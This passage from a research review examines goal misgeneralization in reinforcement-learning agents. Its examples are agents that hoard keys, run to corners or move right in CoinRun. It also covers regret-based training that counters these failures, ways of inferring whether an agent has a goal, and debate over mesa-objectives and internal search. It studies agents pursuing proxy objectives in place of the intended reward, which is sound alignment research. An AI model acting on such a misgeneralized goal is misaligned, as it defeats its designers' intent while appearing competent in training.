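where $C$ is the amount by which proxy-seeking can fall short on each distinguishing level. If 90 per cent of the later levels are distinguishing and $C$ is 0.5, this policy loses more than 0.45 there, after losing no more than 0.01 in training.

The theorem shows only that training could produce such a policy. It doesn't model inductive biases, so it doesn't give the probability of that outcome. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* includes a similar lemma about two goals that lead to identical behaviour in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that a near match between the two goals is enough if training is imprecise, as it always is in practice.

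In the keys-and-chests world, the fraction of return lost in training may be far smaller than $\alpha$. By the earlier calculation, a hoarder that opens every chest 40 steps late loses about 4 per cent of its return. If it does this on 1 per cent of the levels, its average return falls by about 0.04 per cent, so there is very little for training to correct.

### About one level in ten

Domain randomization, the ordinary training method, draws levels at random from a fixed mix. Agents trained this way misgeneralized when less than about 10 per cent of their levels were key-rich. They still did well on key-poor levels, but their return on key-rich levels dropped.

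Training lasted 400 million steps, equivalent to about 3.1 million full-length runs of 128 steps each. A 10 per cent share of key-rich levels therefore amounts to about 310,000 runs. At a 1 per cent share, an agent had about 31,000 runs in key-rich levels and still put too much weight on keys.

An agent that opened all its chests on the last possible step would still keep 88 per cent of its discounted reward, so a loss of more than 12 per cent means that it left some chests shut.

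Abdel Sadek and colleagues also measured how many keys the agents carried, averaged over the whole test, to check that a low return came from pursuing keys and not from general incompetence. They used this number instead of the formula with $\eta$ because they found a proxy objective hard to define for this world. Key-rich levels have only three chests, so an agent that carries more than three keys has collected more than it can use. Agents that earned less from chests carried more keys.

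This is better evidence of hoarding than the 2021 reward curves, but it isn't conclusive, because an agent that wandered aimlessly would also pick up surplus keys. That explanation seems unlikely, since the same agents found keys and opened chests competently in key-poor levels of the same size and wall density.

By contrast, the agents trained only on key-rich levels did worse on key-poor ones, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out they had never encountered. Barnett's argument may apply in reverse here. When keys are everywhere, an agent can head for a chest and pick up a key on the way, so it may never learn to look for one.

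The share of distinguishing levels needed varied between worlds. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version of the corner maze, ordinary training again needed about 10 per cent. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues had found that moving the coin in 2 per cent of the levels was enough, though they tried no smaller share. In a third world, Cheese on a Dish, 1 per cent was enough.

In Cheese on a Dish, a mouse earns reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which lies on a dish in most training levels. In distinguishing levels, the cheese and the dish are usually apart, and the episode ends as soon as the mouse reaches either one. Nothing about the two objects would make a network prefer the dish, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues made the dish more prominent in the input by encoding its location in six identical grids and the cheese's location in only one. When they cut the six grids to one, ordinary training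 became fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels. The number of distinguishing levels needed therefore depends partly on how prominent the proxy is in the input, a factor the theorem leaves out.

Longer training can also help. When 0.1 per cent of levels in the dish world were distinguishing levels, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. This fits the theory, because longer training should bring a policy closer to the optimum and so make $\varepsilon$ smaller. With even fewer distinguishing levels, longer training helped less, and agents still misgeneralized after 1.5 billion steps.

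All these agents trained on the same mix of levels from start to finish. Adding key-rich levels after an agent has learned to hoard keys could work less well, since the agents that Brown and Young trained kept their old values through a second stage of training. But those agents lost no reward by keeping their values, while an agent that hoards keys in a key-rich level loses at least a little.

### Searching for levels with high regret

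Designers who know that key-rich levels matter can add more of them. They might also include many by accident. If a program chose the number of keys and the number of chests independently, each from 1 to 10 with equal probability, keys would outnumber chests in 45 per cent of levels. The tiny shares of key-rich levels in these experiments represent a harder problem, in which some rare kind of level matters and nobody knows which kind.

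Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to find such levels through regret, meaning how far an agent's return falls short of the best possible return on the same level:

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

A second program, called the adversary, selects training levels where the agent's regret is high. The agent trains on them, its regret there falls, and the adversary moves on to other levels. The ideal end point is a policy whose regret is as small as possible on the worst mix of levels the adversary could choose:

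$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\Lambda}\, G^{R}(\pi;\Lambda).$$

This criterion, minimax expected regret, comes from statistical decision theory.

Suppose an agent opens one of the three chests in each key-rich level, and returns are divided by three so that they range from 0 to 1. The agent loses about 0.67 on each such level. If 1 per cent of the levels are key-rich, its average loss in ordinary training is about 0.007. If an adversary trained the agent only on key-rich levels, the average loss would be about 0.67.

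The second theorem guarantees that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax value is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return on every mix of levels from the same space, whatever the proxy and however rare the distinguishing levels were. The proof requires the policy to receive the whole level as input, so that one policy could in principle play every level perfectly. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is then zero, and a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of zero has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix, including the one it is given later. The converse also holds, so a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on every possible mix must be within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax value.

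Choosing levels with high regret is different from choosing levels where the agent scores badly. An unsolvable level gives a low score but has zero regret, since no policy could do better there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an adversary that picked the levels with the lowest returns, and it selected many unsolvable ones. In the corner world, for most training mixes, the cheese was unreachable in around 80 per cent of the levels the adversary kept, compared with about 18 per cent of ordinary training levels. Agents trained this way did poorly even on ordinary levels, probably because they hardly ever received a reward to learn from.

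They tested two existing regret-based methods. The simpler one, robust prioritized level replay, keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In some rounds it generates new levels and estimates the agent's regret on them, without training. In others it trains the agent on levels from the store and updates the estimates. The store keeps the levels with the highest regret, so the agent can train many times on a rare level where its regret is high.

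The other method, ACCEL, also edits the levels in its store. It makes 12 small random changes to a level, such as adding a wall or moving a key, and keeps the new version if the agent's regret there is high. In the main experiments, the edits never changed the number of keys or chests. ACCEL could therefore turn one key-rich level into hundreds of similar ones, but its edits couldn't make a key-rich level out of one that wasn't already key-rich.

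Both methods need extra simulation to estimate regret. In the keys-and-chests world, a run took about 110 minutes, compared with 60 for ordinary training with the same number of steps. The extra time alone probably doesn't explain their advantage. In the dish world, when distinguishing levels were very rare, most of the regret-based methods did better after 200 million steps than ordinary training did after 1.5 billion.

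### When the best possible score is a guess

The adversary needs the best possible return on a level to calculate regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared using an exact value with using an estimate, and in the keys-and-chests world, whether ACCEL helped depended on which one the adversary used.

For the exact value, a program first finds the shortest distance between every pair of objects. It then tries every sequence that could open three chests. In a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, there are 6 orders for the keys and 720 ways to choose three chests in order. There are 5 ways to interleave them so that a key is always available for the next chest. That makes

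$$6 \times 720 \times 5 = 21{,}600$$

sequences, and the best one gives the maximum return. The number is the same with 10 keys and 3 chests.

With this exact value, ACCEL was robust to goal misgeneralization at every positive share of key-rich levels tested, including 1 in 100,000. At that share, a whole run would generate only about 30 new key-rich levels, and the rest had to come from editing. When the share was zero, ACCEL had no key-rich levels to edit and failed. A variant whose edits could change the numbers of keys and chests succeeded even at zero, but it chose at random, with equal odds, whether keys or chests would be scarce, so about half of its edited levels were key-rich by design.

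The estimate uses only the agent's own record. It takes the highest return the agent has ever achieved on a level and subtracts its current average. This works if the agent sometimes does well by luck, as a mouse in the corner maze may do when it stumbles on the cheese. In a key-rich level, the agent would have to stumble on several chests in one episode, and chests are scarce there. An invented pair of levels shows how the estimate can mislead the adversary:

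| Level | Best possible | Agent's best so far | Agent's average | True regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-rich | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Key-poor | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The adversary would keep the key-poor level and drop the key-rich one, although the agent has four times as much to learn from the key-rich level.

With estimated regret in the keys-and-chests world, the adversary selected key-rich levels no more often than they arose by chance. ACCEL then did worse on key-rich levels than ordinary training did. The bad estimates also hurt ACCEL more than they hurt the simpler replay method. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's greater flexibility became a disadvantage because it could multiply the wrong levels. Another possible reason is that an edited level is new, so the agent has had few chances to record a good score on it.

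The theory allows for an imperfect adversary, but the guarantee weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon + \delta$ if the adversary's chosen mix falls short of the worst possible regret by up to $\delta$. In the invented example, the adversary chooses a level with a regret of 0.5 instead of one with a regret of 2. This shortfall of 1.5 becomes 0.5 when rewards are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so an agent could lose half of the possible reward and still satisfy the guarantee.

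The exact calculation is not a general solution because it relies on rules and a map specific to this world. The number of sequences also grows quickly, from 21,600 to about 68 million with 6 keys and 6 chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate network to estimate how well an agent could do on each level, or using a critic's predictions.

Later work confirms that the estimate is a weak point in other environments too. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that current approximations of regret fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem gets worse as environments grow. It proposes a measure called Maximised Negative Advantage, which outperformed the existing approximations in the paper's experiments. A negative advantage means that a move turned out worse than expected.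 The measure might suit the keys-and-chests world, since a critic trained on key-poor levels would predict that each new key leads to a chest, and surplus keys would fall short of that prediction. But Mead and colleagues aimed to improve generalization overall, and only an experiment could show whether their measure picks out the levels where an agent hoards keys.

### What the guarantee requires

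Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the training program can generate distinguishing levels, but not that the designers can recognise them or know the proxy. With keys and chests, generating such levels takes a change of only two numbers, but in general a search for high-regret levels can't find a kind that the program can't generate. When every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, they point to other approaches, such as letting an agent in unfamiliar surroundings accept a penalty to ask an expert for help.

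They also assume that the reward is correct on the rare levels. That holds here, because a chest is worth 1 however many keys there are. In a more complicated task, designers may have written the reward with ordinary situations in mind, and it may be wrong in the unusual ones that the adversary selects. More training on those situations would then teach the agent to pursue the mistaken reward.

The guarantee also weakens when the agent can't see the whole level. Suppose two levels look identical from the start, but the chest is down the left path in one and down the right path in the other, and the agent has time to try only one path. No policy can do well in both, so the worst-case regret can never fall below 0.5. If the agent also hoards keys in another level and loses an avoidable 0.4 there, the adversary gains nothing by selecting that level, because 0.4 is less than 0.5. Beukman, Coward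 and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, had already described this stagnation, in which the adversary keeps sampling levels where regret can't fall further, and proposed a refinement of the criterion. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect that a similar refinement could restore the guarantee. Their own agents always saw the whole grid, so this problem didn't arise.

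Even with a full view, the trained agents fell short of the ideal policy in the theorem. For the corner world, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents in one maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions. Agents trained with the more advanced methods collected the cheese in more of these positions, but some agents still failed when it was on particular squares.

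## What behaviour can show about an agent's goal

Both the 2021 agent and the agents that Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained on very few key-rich levels carried more keys than they could use. This doesn't by itself show that their goal was keys. Several descriptions fit what researchers saw, and they imply different behaviour in levels that nobody seems to have tried.

### Four descriptions of the key collector

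The simplest description is that the agent wants keys. It might instead value both keys and opened chests, the kind of objective Rohin Shah thought easiest to produce. It might want only chests but overestimate how many keys it needs. Or it might not want anything, and move by reflex towards the nearest thing that looks like a key, and towards a chest when no key is in view.

Three new levels would help to separate these descriptions. The first has keys but no chests. In the second, the agent starts with keys and the level contains only chests. The third has two keys, one of which is behind a wall. That key is closer in a straight line but takes more steps to reach than the other.

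| Description | Keys, no chests | Keys in hand, only chests left | Two keys, one behind a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants keys | Collects the keys | Has no reason to visit the chests | Takes the shorter walk |
| Values keys and chests | Collects the keys | Opens the chests | Takes the shorter walk |
| Wants chests, overestimates the keys needed | Leaves the keys | Opens the chests | Takes the shorter walk |
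| Moves to the nearest key-like image | Collects the keys | Drifts to a chest, or chases the key icons | Heads for the wall |

So far, the evidence comes from ordinary mazes with many keys. The 2021 agent took detours to collect every key, which favours the first description, but an agent that wanted only keys would have had no reason to go back for the last chest. A reader of *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), the post that announced the experiments, asked whether the agent went on to open all the chests when it didn't get stuck on the key icons, but got no answer there.

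The hypothesis that an agent values both keys and chests explains why it returns to the last chest. It also fits the 2025 agents, which carried surplus keys but still opened some chests. Its weakness is that an observer can adjust the value of a key relative to a chest to fit many different mixtures of keys and chests. A fair test would estimate this relative value from one set of levels and use it to predict the agent's choices in another, much as Brown and Young did with colours and shapes.

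The training levels support the idea that the agent wants chests and overestimates how many keys it needs, since every extra key in those levels made it possible to open another chest. It is hard to tell this mistake from a desire for keys by behaviour alone. Suppose an agent values a chest at 1 and expects an extra key to lead to another chest with probability 0.3. In most levels, it will go as far out of its way for the key as an agent that knows the key is useless but values the key itself at 0.3.

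An agent might hoard keys because it wants them, or because it wants chests but misjudges the use of a key. Langosco and colleagues write that an agent's capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and its goals to understanding the reward. An agent that misjudged the use of a key would be wrong about how the environment works, so its hoarding would be closer to a capability failure. The researchers' definition of goal misgeneralization avoids the need to tell these cases apart, because it requires only that the agent appear to optimize a different reward.

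The best evidence for a reflex is that the 2021 agent sometimes chased the icons of keys it was already carrying. The maze network that responded to the straight-line distance to the cheese adds some support. But the reflex can't be very crude, because the agent found its way through mazes with dead ends. Hoarding also doesn't require confusion about icons, since the 2025 agents hoarded keys even though they received carried and loose keys as separate inputs.

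Of the four explanations, a pure desire for keys fits the observations worst. The observations don't show which of the other three is right, and a network could easily combine them.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison between goals and reflexes into a calculation. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two ways of predicting a thing's behaviour. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and the thing's construction. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent acting on beliefs and desires.

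Whether a system is better described by its goal or by its mechanism depends on the system. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it gets too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contains a network that plays well even without looking ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot.

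Orseau and colleagues call a system an agent when they describe it by the function it optimizes, and a device when they describe it by how its outputs depend on its inputs. Langosco and colleagues adopted this distinction for their formal definition of goal misgeneralization. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, meaning a record of what the system observed and did. Two sums measure how well each kind of description explains it:

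$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

The first sum runs over possible reward functions $R$, and the second over possible devices $d$. Each $\eta$ is a prior, the weight an observer gives to a candidate before seeing the trajectory. If agents and devices start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

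$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}.$$

The observer also has to decide how well an agent pursues its goal. Orseau and colleagues assume that the agent makes one of the best moves with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other move with probability $\varepsilon$, then average over every value of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1. This lets the observer recognise both clumsy and perfect agents.

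Suppose that a system walks 20 steps down a winding corridor to a particular square, and that at each step only one of the four possible moves brings it closer. If 400 squares are equally likely goals, the right goal alone contributes

$$\frac{1}{400}\int_0^1 (1-\varepsilon)^{20}\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{400}\times\frac{1}{21} = \frac{1}{8{,}400}.$$

Guessing each move at random would give the path a probability of $1/4^{20}$, or about 1 in 1.1 trillion. The path is about 130 million times more probable if the agent has the goal than if it moves at random. The observer then has to check whether some simple reflex explains the path even better.

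In Orseau and colleagues' gridworld, the calculation mostly matched common sense. It classed a system that ran in circles as a device and one that went straight to a balloon as an agent. Another system took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36, but the calculation still classed it as an agent because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. It classed a system that followed the walls as a device, because a rule for turning when a wall is in front explains the system's path better than a goal of avoiding walls.

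### Scripted paths on a 20 by 20 grid

Under Langosco and colleagues' formal definition, a policy misgeneralizes if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. They checked this definition on a 20 by 20 grid with four kinds of trajectory, each beginning at a random square:

- In the training case, the system takes the shortest path to a fixed goal.
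- In the misgeneralizing case, the goal has moved, but the system takes the shortest path to the old location.
- In the capability failure, the system moves at random for 50 steps. If it happens to cross the one path it has memorised, it follows that path to the goal.
- In the robust case, the goal has moved and the system takes the shortest path to the new location.

The scores below are negative natural logarithms of the two sums, so a lower score means a better explanation.

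| Trajectory | Score as an agent | Score as a device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Misgeneralizing | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation distinguishes misgeneralization from capability failure, as Langosco and colleagues wanted, but not from success, because the robust system also gets 0.9999. The reward distinguishes those two, and applying Bayes' rule again gives the probability of each candidate goal.

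The device verdict for the capability failure is weak evidence of a reflex. Giving each of the four directions equal probability on all 50 random moves would score $50 \ln 4 \approx 69.3$, and the device score is 69. No reflex explains this trajectory well. The goals explain it slightly worse, so the verdict shows mainly that no goal was found. Orseau and colleagues got a similar result for 100 random moves, where the device explanation won with a probability of 0.92 although both explanations were poor.

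A more basic limit is that Langosco and colleagues scripted all of these trajectories. They designed the misgeneralizing one to match what their trained maze agents did, but didn't apply the calculation to a trained network. The experiment therefore shows that the definition gives sensible answers when we already know the right ones. It gives no new evidence about the agents that ran to the corner or collected keys.

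### The choice of goals and reflexes

The calculation included only single squares as goals, one of which was the square where the true goal currently was. Single squares can represent "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese", but not "collect keys", because an agent that collects eight keys in turn heads for eight different squares. Most of its moves look like mistakes if any one of those squares is taken as the goal.

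Orseau and colleagues ran into this problem with a system that set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. When they allowed only one goal per trajectory, the system scored 92.1 as an agent and 64.5 as a device (lower is better), so it looked like a device. When they allowed an agent to switch goals occasionally, the same path scored 30.3 as an agent, so the system looked like an agent. Langosco and colleagues' version doesn't allow switching, so it could easily classify a skilful key collector as a device.

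An experimenter could add goals of the form "collect everything in this set". A level with 10 keys and 3 chests has 13 objects, so there are $2^{13} - 1 = 8{,}191$ such goals. If all of them are equally likely, naming the right one adds $\ln 8{,}191 \approx 9.0$ to the score, compared with 6.0 for naming one of 400 squares. A long, purposeful trajectory would easily offset that. Most of the computation would go into working out the best moves for every set.

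The choice of devices matters just as much. Langosco and colleagues' devices react to the kind of square next to them in the direction of their last move, so none could carry out the reflex "move to the nearest key" when the key is across the room. If the calculation included "collect keys" among the goals but kept these devices, it would probably classify a key-seeking reflex as an agent. A trained network receives an image of the maze, so a fair comparison needs reflexes that can use that image too.

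Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is hard to define. Orseau and colleagues go further and say that every physical system can be described as either an agent or a device. In their view, the probability given to a description measures how much sense it makes to an observer with particular background knowledge. A probability of 0.9999 therefore depends on the list of candidates.

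### When an objective is informative

If the list of candidate goals is long enough, everything has a goal, because one of the candidates will reward exactly what the thing does. This is why a bottle cap has a behavioral objective in the sense that Hubinger and colleagues use. Such an objective would explain every detour the key collector takes and every failed attempt to grab an icon, but it couldn't be used to predict any of them.

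MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, describe two ways to exclude such objectives. An observer can penalise complicated ones, or can consider only objectives that depend on results in the world, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and not on the actions themselves. Their own measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, allows the second approach. In a grid with four possible moves it is

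$$\max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{4}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the actual policy, which makes move $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The comparison policy $\pi_\beta$ pursues the candidate objective with a reliability set by $\beta$. The formula measures how much better an observer can predict the moves by assuming the agent pursues that objective than by guessing.

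In MacDermott and colleagues' simplest example, a mouse chooses once between left and right, and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction based on wanting cheese gives an average log probability of −0.50, while guessing at random gives −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always went away from it would get the same score, because the measure does not distinguish seeking the cheese from avoiding it.

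MacDermott and colleagues also found that doing well at an easy task is weak evidence of a goal. In a small gridworld, they measured how goal-directed optimal policies were towards reaching a target region. The score fell as they enlarged the region, because many other policies would also have reached it. For the same reason, the key collector's detours are better evidence of what it values than the number of keys it picks up.

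They prove that if an agent's decisions can affect a final result only through an intermediate variable, the agent will look at least as goal-directed towards that variable as towards the result. Keys don't meet this condition exactly, because the agent also has to walk to a chest, but they come close in the training levels, which have many chests.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. One of their objections is that a goal can always be made more precise, and each added condition gives a slightly different goal. If a mouse wants cheese, they ask whether it wants this piece or any piece, and whether it wants to eat it now or claim it for later. They conclude that such a measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

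Saying that the key collector "wants keys" could mean that it wants to pick keys up or that it wants to have them. Opening a chest uses up a key, so an agent that wanted to have keys should walk around chests, while one that only wanted to pick them up would have no reason to. A level with a chest in the middle of a wide corridor would show which reading fits, but there would then be another pair of readings to separate.

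Their objection rules out a complete and final statement of the agent's goal. It matters less for an ordinary prediction such as "this agent will make long detours for keys it can't use", which is either true or false in a given set of levels. Orseau and colleagues had already accepted that their measure depends on the observer.

### Separating aims from abilities and beliefs

An agent can miss a goal because it isn't pursuing it or because it isn't able to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing an agent's result with what its abilities would allow:

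$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual return} - \text{random return}}{\text{best return given its abilities} - \text{random return}}.$$

In one study, researchers estimated language models' abilities by testing parts of a task separately, then checked whether the models used those abilities on the whole task. A model that could accurately estimate the height of one block by taking many noisy measurements often took too few when it had to build the tallest tower from several blocks. Most of the models, which were current in spring 2025, were not fully goal-directed by this standard.

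The method would suit the key collector. An experimenter could take key-rich levels, remove the surplus keys and count the chests the same network opens. Suppose it opens 2.8 on average without the surplus keys and 1.7 with them, and a random agent opens 0.6. Its goal-directedness towards chests would be $(1.7 - 0.6)/(2.8 - 0.6) = 0.5$. A general inability to navigate couldn't explain the shortfall, because the agent opens more chests when the surplus keys are gone.

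The score depends on which goal the experimenter puts into the formula. Everitt and colleagues note that psychologists distinguish goal-directed actions from habits, which are relatively insensitive to the value of their results. If an agent keeps gathering keys in a level without chests, its behaviour looks habitual if the goal is chests but goal-directed if the goal is keys.

Mistaken beliefs are harder to separate from aims. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model with public weights, on grids written as text. In one version, the maze contained a key but no door for it to open. The model reached its destination in 98.9 per cent of runs but picked up the useless key in 17 per cent. Of its few wasteful moves, 75 per cent were towards the key. When two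 paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. It would then have come to favour keys differently from the maze agents, which started from random weights. Since the behaviour is similar, this is a reason not to infer how an agent came to favour keys just from seeing that it does. The model's preference is also rather weak, and few people would say that its goal was keys when it nearly always reached the destination.

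To study the model's beliefs, Arghal and colleagues trained a small classifier to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the true map were right on the reconstructed one. Many errors may therefore come from an inaccurate internal map rather than the lack of a goal. Some moves would match by chance, though. Simple attempts to alter the internal activity also did not reliably change the model's behaviour, so the model may not use the reconstructed map to choose its moves.

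A similar study of the key collector could check whether its network represents the number of chests remaining. If the network tracked that number accurately and the agent still went after surplus keys, it would be harder to argue that the agent's goal was to open chests and that it had misjudged how many keys it needed.

### Whether the agent wants reward

Another possible description is that the agent wants reward but is bad at getting it in the new levels. Turner disputes this in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. He thinks training with policy gradients doesn't generally produce such agents.

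Turner imagines an agent that gets reward for putting away trash in a blue room. One could expect it to develop the thought "if putting trash away leads to reward, do it" or, equally, "if putting trash away leads to the wall being blue, do it", and Turner asks why anyone would consider either. The key collector is an even clearer case because its only input was an image of the maze and the keys it carried. Its network would have had to form a concept of reward without ever receiving reward as an input.

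Turner also argues that reward is better understood as a schedule for strengthening behaviour than as a statement of how good each outcome is. This makes the reflex description more plausible, since the agent moved towards keys before it was rewarded in nearly every successful training episode. But it doesn't rule out goals, and Turner expects some trained agents to care about things like putting trash away.

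*when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on a forum in response to Turner's essay, cites a counterargument by the writer gwern, that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner agrees that reward is the target for AIXI, a theoretical agent that explicitly maximizes it, and that the choice of algorithm might matter. But the 2021 key collector learned through PPO, one of the algorithms his essay covers.

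### One network, two favourites

If a goal is something inside the agent, we should be able to locate it. An experiment on CoinRun shows why this can be difficult. The CoinRun agent has one network with two outputs, a policy and a critic that forecasts reward.

The coin was always next to the end wall in training, so the agent might have learned either to move right or to get to the wall, and its behaviour on ordinary levels couldn't distinguish the two. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. The policy's behaviour therefore fits the first goal, but in a typical run the critic's value estimate was highest just before the agent passed through the wall, which fits the second.

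It makes more sense to attribute the goal to the policy than to the critic, at least if the goal is supposed to explain behaviour. As jbkjr and Langosco point out, the agent doesn't use the critic's estimate to choose its actions. The critic helps to shape the policy during training, but removing it afterwards wouldn't change how the agent moves.

The critic's output is a forecast of reward, although it is the nearest thing in the network to a judgement of how good a situation is. The critic gives a high estimate at the wall because reward always followed there in training, just as a weather forecaster may predict rain without wanting it. Langosco and colleagues describe the actor and the critic as having different proxy objectives, which is reasonable shorthand as long as readers don't mistake the critic's forecast for a desire.

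The policy outputs only probabilities for the next move, and "move right" is a summary of many such outputs. That summary may correspond to one identifiable thing in the network or to a large collection of separate responses.

### Goals as descriptions and as inner facts

MacDermott and colleagues base their measure of goal-directedness on Dennett's idea that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. By this standard, "it values keys even when they are useless" is a good description of the key collector if it predicts the agent's detours better than equally simple alternatives do. This description is compatible with an account of the network's weights, just as "it wants to win at Go" is compatible with a list of AlphaGo's weights.

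Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a network that doesn't search internally has no mesa-objective, however purposeful its behaviour looks. Two networks could therefore behave identically in every level even though only one of them has a mesa-objective.

The main weakness of describing an agent by its goal is that the description may fit only the levels on which the agent was observed. "Get to the wall" described the CoinRun agent very well until someone made the wall permeable. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can change with the situations in which it is taken. They suggest that a true goal, unlike a spurious one, might be one that still predicts behaviour when an experimenter intervenes on the environment.

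This suggestion brings the two views closer together, because someone who believes in inner goals would recommend the same experiments. The views still differ about an agent that will face situations nobody can test in advance. If a goal is only a description of past behaviour, several descriptions may fit equally well but imply different behaviour in the new situation, and nothing yet makes one of them correct. But if the network contains a mechanism that represents keys as something to reach, finding it could show which description will hold.

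## Whether the agents search for a goal internally

Hubinger and colleagues devised the red door maze to illustrate a mesa-objective, which by their definition requires an internal search. Researchers later trained agents that often went to the wrong places, but a network can do that whether or not it searches internally. People disagreed from the start about whether it matters if a network searches. Since 2023, researchers have looked inside several trained networks to see what they compute.

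### Heuristics that also generalize

Hubinger thought that a model without an internal search has no objective that could fail to generalize, so the green arrow failure requires such a search. He suspected that common network designs might learn to search by default, though he wasn't confident.

Shah disagreed. A network can learn heuristics, or rules of thumb, that don't look like search but still work well in unfamiliar situations. An observer could infer a behavioral objective from what such a network does, but Shah didn't expect anyone to find that objective by looking inside the network.

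Barnett used his keys-and-chests world to make a similar point. In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow*, a discussion of one of his posts, he describes an agent that moves towards any key in sight and follows the wall if there are no keys. A small feedforward network, which passes each image through its layers once, could compute this rule. It would compare options only at the end, when it picks the move with the highest output.

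Barnett also imagined a lunar lander that learns a separate heuristic for each kind of situation and switches between them. If every landing pad in training is red, these heuristics may fire the thrusters based on where the red ground is. The lander could then touch down smoothly on the wrong patch of red ground without comparing any plans. In the thread *Computing the fastest route to Paris doesn’t involve search?*, he offered this as a counterexample to the view that inner alignment fails only when an internal search has the wrong objective. Someone could describe the lander as searching, but he thought that would be unnatural.

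These examples show that competent behaviour towards a wrong target doesn't logically require search. They don't refute Hubinger's statement as he meant it, because he used "objective" for the standard that a search applies. Langosco and colleagues remark in a footnote that, under a broad enough definition of mesa-optimization, goal misgeneralization may be the same thing as mesa-optimization with a wrong objective. They preferred a term that doesn't depend on the notion of optimization. One of them later commented that their statement that they had not demonstrated mesa-optimization depended on how the term is defined, and that it is reasonable to call an agent that reliably solves mazes an optimizer even if it doesn't search explicitly.

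### Breadth-first search for a red door

In a beginners' retelling of the red door maze, the network runs breadth-first search, a standard method for finding shortest routes. The method lists every square one step from the start, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches a red door. It then traces the route back. The contrasting example is an image classifier that has learned to look for white animals instead of cats.

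A reader asked how the maze network differed from the classifier, since both had learned a feature that matched the right answer only in training. The writer replied that the maze network runs a search, whereas the classifier applies a set of rules. The reader objected that breadth-first search is also a set of rules, and that one could probably describe the classifier's rules as a search. The writer admitted not knowing a simple way to distinguish the two.

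Hubinger and colleagues' definition gives at least a partial answer. It requires a search through possible outputs or plans. This includes the maze network, whose breadth-first search goes through routes that the agent could take. The reader's imagined classifier divides a picture into patches of similar colour and outputs "cat" if any patch is nearly white. The definition excludes this classifier because it searches through parts of the picture.

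A lookup table would also be excluded, because it could store the right route for every maze without comparing anything. But there are 557,568,000 ways to build a 5 by 5 maze with exactly one path between any two squares, and the table would need an entry for each, even with a fixed start and door. Breadth-first search never has to examine more than the maze's 25 squares. A small network that solves nearly every new maze must therefore compute its routes somehow, though it may use a method other than breadth-first search.

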